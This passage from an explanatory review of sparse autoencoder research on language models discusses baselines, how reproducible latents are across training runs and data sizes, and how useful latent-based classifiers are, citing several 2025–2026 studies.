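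Like the results from random models, these baselines weaken the inference that an autoencoder with good scores has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend running all three baselines alongside any new design. Clearly beating the baselines on a measure would be much stronger evidence for a new method than a high score alone.

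### Different runs, different latents

If a dictionary lists the model's own features, training the autoencoder again should produce the same list. Bricken and colleagues ran a stricter test, comparing two language models trained from different random starting points. For the latents they chose to study closely, including the one for Arabic script, activations correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 with those of the best match in the other model.

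This makes it unlikely that those latents are accidents of one training run. But it can't separate what the models learned from what is in the text, because both models were given the same text and Arabic script stands out in it. The latents were also hand-picked, so the correlations don't show how much of a whole dictionary would reappear.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this for whole dictionaries. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. They then paired the two sets of latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least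 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and only 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

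Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 for detection. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better explanations on average, but a good explanation doesn't mean that a latent will reappear.

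Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the hidden states rather than a complete list of what the model uses. That conclusion is sound for the dictionaries they tested, but a latent with no match in a second dictionary may still be meaningful. If the second dictionary splits the same concept among three narrower latents, or merges it with another concept, no single latent will match.

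The autoencoder's design also strongly affects how many latents are shared. Earlier work with ReLU autoencoders and smaller dictionaries found that over 90 per cent of latents in GPT-2 were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirm that an L1 penalty gives more overlap than TopK, and that larger dictionaries and a higher L0 reduce it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

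Removing some of the stable latents from the reconstructions damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, but the larger number removed more than makes up for that. Their explanations also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones.

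The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run but lay mostly in the same region of the space, so these latents were not pure noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features in general directions and placed 20 more in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An autoencoder can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, much as it can divide a circle of weekdays in more than one way. In this case the plane belongs to the model, but the autoencoder determines the individual latents within it. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents in a real model may have other causes.

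Their most informative control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Its latents could still get high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues would predict, but hardly any were stable. Both models processed the same text, so if patterns in the text were enough to make latents recur, they should have recurred in the random model too. Repeatability therefore measures something that readability scores don't. Among these controls, it is the best evidence that about half of a dictionary reflects what the model learned.

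A dictionary that is repeatable across training runs can still be wrong. Absorption and the mixing caused by a low L0 both follow from the loss, so the same mistakes can appear in every training run. With similar L0, an L1 autoencoder had 81 per cent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

More training data makes dictionaries more repeatable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million hidden states and matched each dictionary to one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. These are the percentages for Gemma-2-2B:

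| Training data | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28 | 2 |
| 25 million | 41 | 17 |
| 50 million | 47 | 29 |

Reconstruction was already near its final quality at the smaller sizes. Even at 5 million, two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents had the same partner by both encoder and decoder, but the paired latents' directions differed too much to count as shared. Such partners can have unrelated meanings. In one pair of ReLU latents with a similarity of around 0.5, one responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

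The percentages may even be too favourable. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index number. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights, which would make matches more likely. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million vectors in 2023, so many of their latents might not have reappeared with more data, although their models and dictionaries were smaller.

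More data alone may not make every latent stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only if training finds the best possible solution and that solution is unique. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent. A more practical remedy is to pool the dictionaries from several runs and keep the directions that recur most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

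### Classifiers built on latents

A dictionary could be useful even if it is an imperfect list of the model's features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property from a model's hidden states. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

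For each task, the researchers found the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. The alternative classifiers used the hidden states directly and ranged from logistic regression, which learns one direction, to small neural networks. To imitate how someone would choose a method in practice, the researchers picked whichever did best on a validation set and measured it on new examples. They then checked whether including the latent-based classifiers among the options improved the result.

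With plenty of data, it made the result slightly worse on average. The latent-based classifier won the validation round in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and a method that wins there can still do worse on new examples. The researchers hadn't expected much gain under such easy conditions, since ordinary classifiers have all the data they need. They expected latents to help in four harder situations:

- very few training examples, down to two;
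- very unequal classes, with as few as 5 per cent of the examples in one of them;
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples;
- test examples that differ from the training examples, such as text in another language.

If a single latent already represents the concept, a classifier should need only a few examples to find it. But latents did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first three situations, and in the fourth they often did worse than logistic regression.

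Part of the failure in the fourth situation came from latents unrelated to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. OpenAI's o1 ranked the latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On this task and one other, using only the top-ranked latent worked better than using all eight, so the descriptions were good enough to help improve a classifier. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that when they used latents to spot mislabelled data and misleading correlations, simple methods without an autoencoder could do much the same.

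This is strong evidence that latents are not useful for detecting a concept for which someone already has labelled examples. It has little bearing on whether latents are readable, and it is only mild evidence about whether they are the model's units. Logistic regression can use whatever direction best fits the labels, and it has access to the whole hidden state, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A latent with gaps from absorption is at a disadvantage even if it corresponds to a real feature.

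Kantamneni and colleagues list two earlier negative results. Latents were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, and fixing the values of latents removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than simpler methods did. They also list three successes. Marks and others used circuits of latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Smith and Brinkmann used latents to identify undesirable features in a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people like. Karvonen and others found that switching off latents was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues call these successes promising, but each concerns a single case, and the alternatives were not always strong.

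### Effects and discoveries

The strongest evidence that latents belong to the model comes from changing them one at a time, as Bricken and colleagues did with a latent that fires on Arabic text and Liu and Deng did with latents in larger models. Text statistics could explain why the Arabic latent fires, but not why removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters in particular.

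These tests are harder to pass with a random dictionary than the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. In that test, a training procedure selects a set of latents to transfer, and many different sets drawn from tens of thousands of latents might work. A test of one latent whose effect is predicted beforehand is much less likely to succeed by chance. Running it on a soft-frozen dictionary would show how much of the effect depends on learning the right direction. It would also help to test stable and unstable latents separately, since an average over both could hide a large difference.

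Causal evidence can show that a latent's direction matters to the model's computation without showing that the latent is one of the units into which that computation divides. A latent that mixed two real features, or captured only a narrow part of one, would also have an effect.

Latents may be most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A classifier needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend this use in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites it along with a paper from the same group on generating hypotheses. Smith and Brinkmann's preference model provides one example of discovery. Bricken and colleagues provide another, a latent for base64 strings that contain ordinary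 text, which they had not set out to find.

Discovery also requires less of a dictionary than a complete account of the model would. A person can decode the strings and check what they contain, whether or not the latent reappears in another run. Differences between runs can help, because a second dictionary may contain readable latents that the first one lacks. But discovery cannot show that nothing is missing, so it cannot confirm that a model has no representation of deception.
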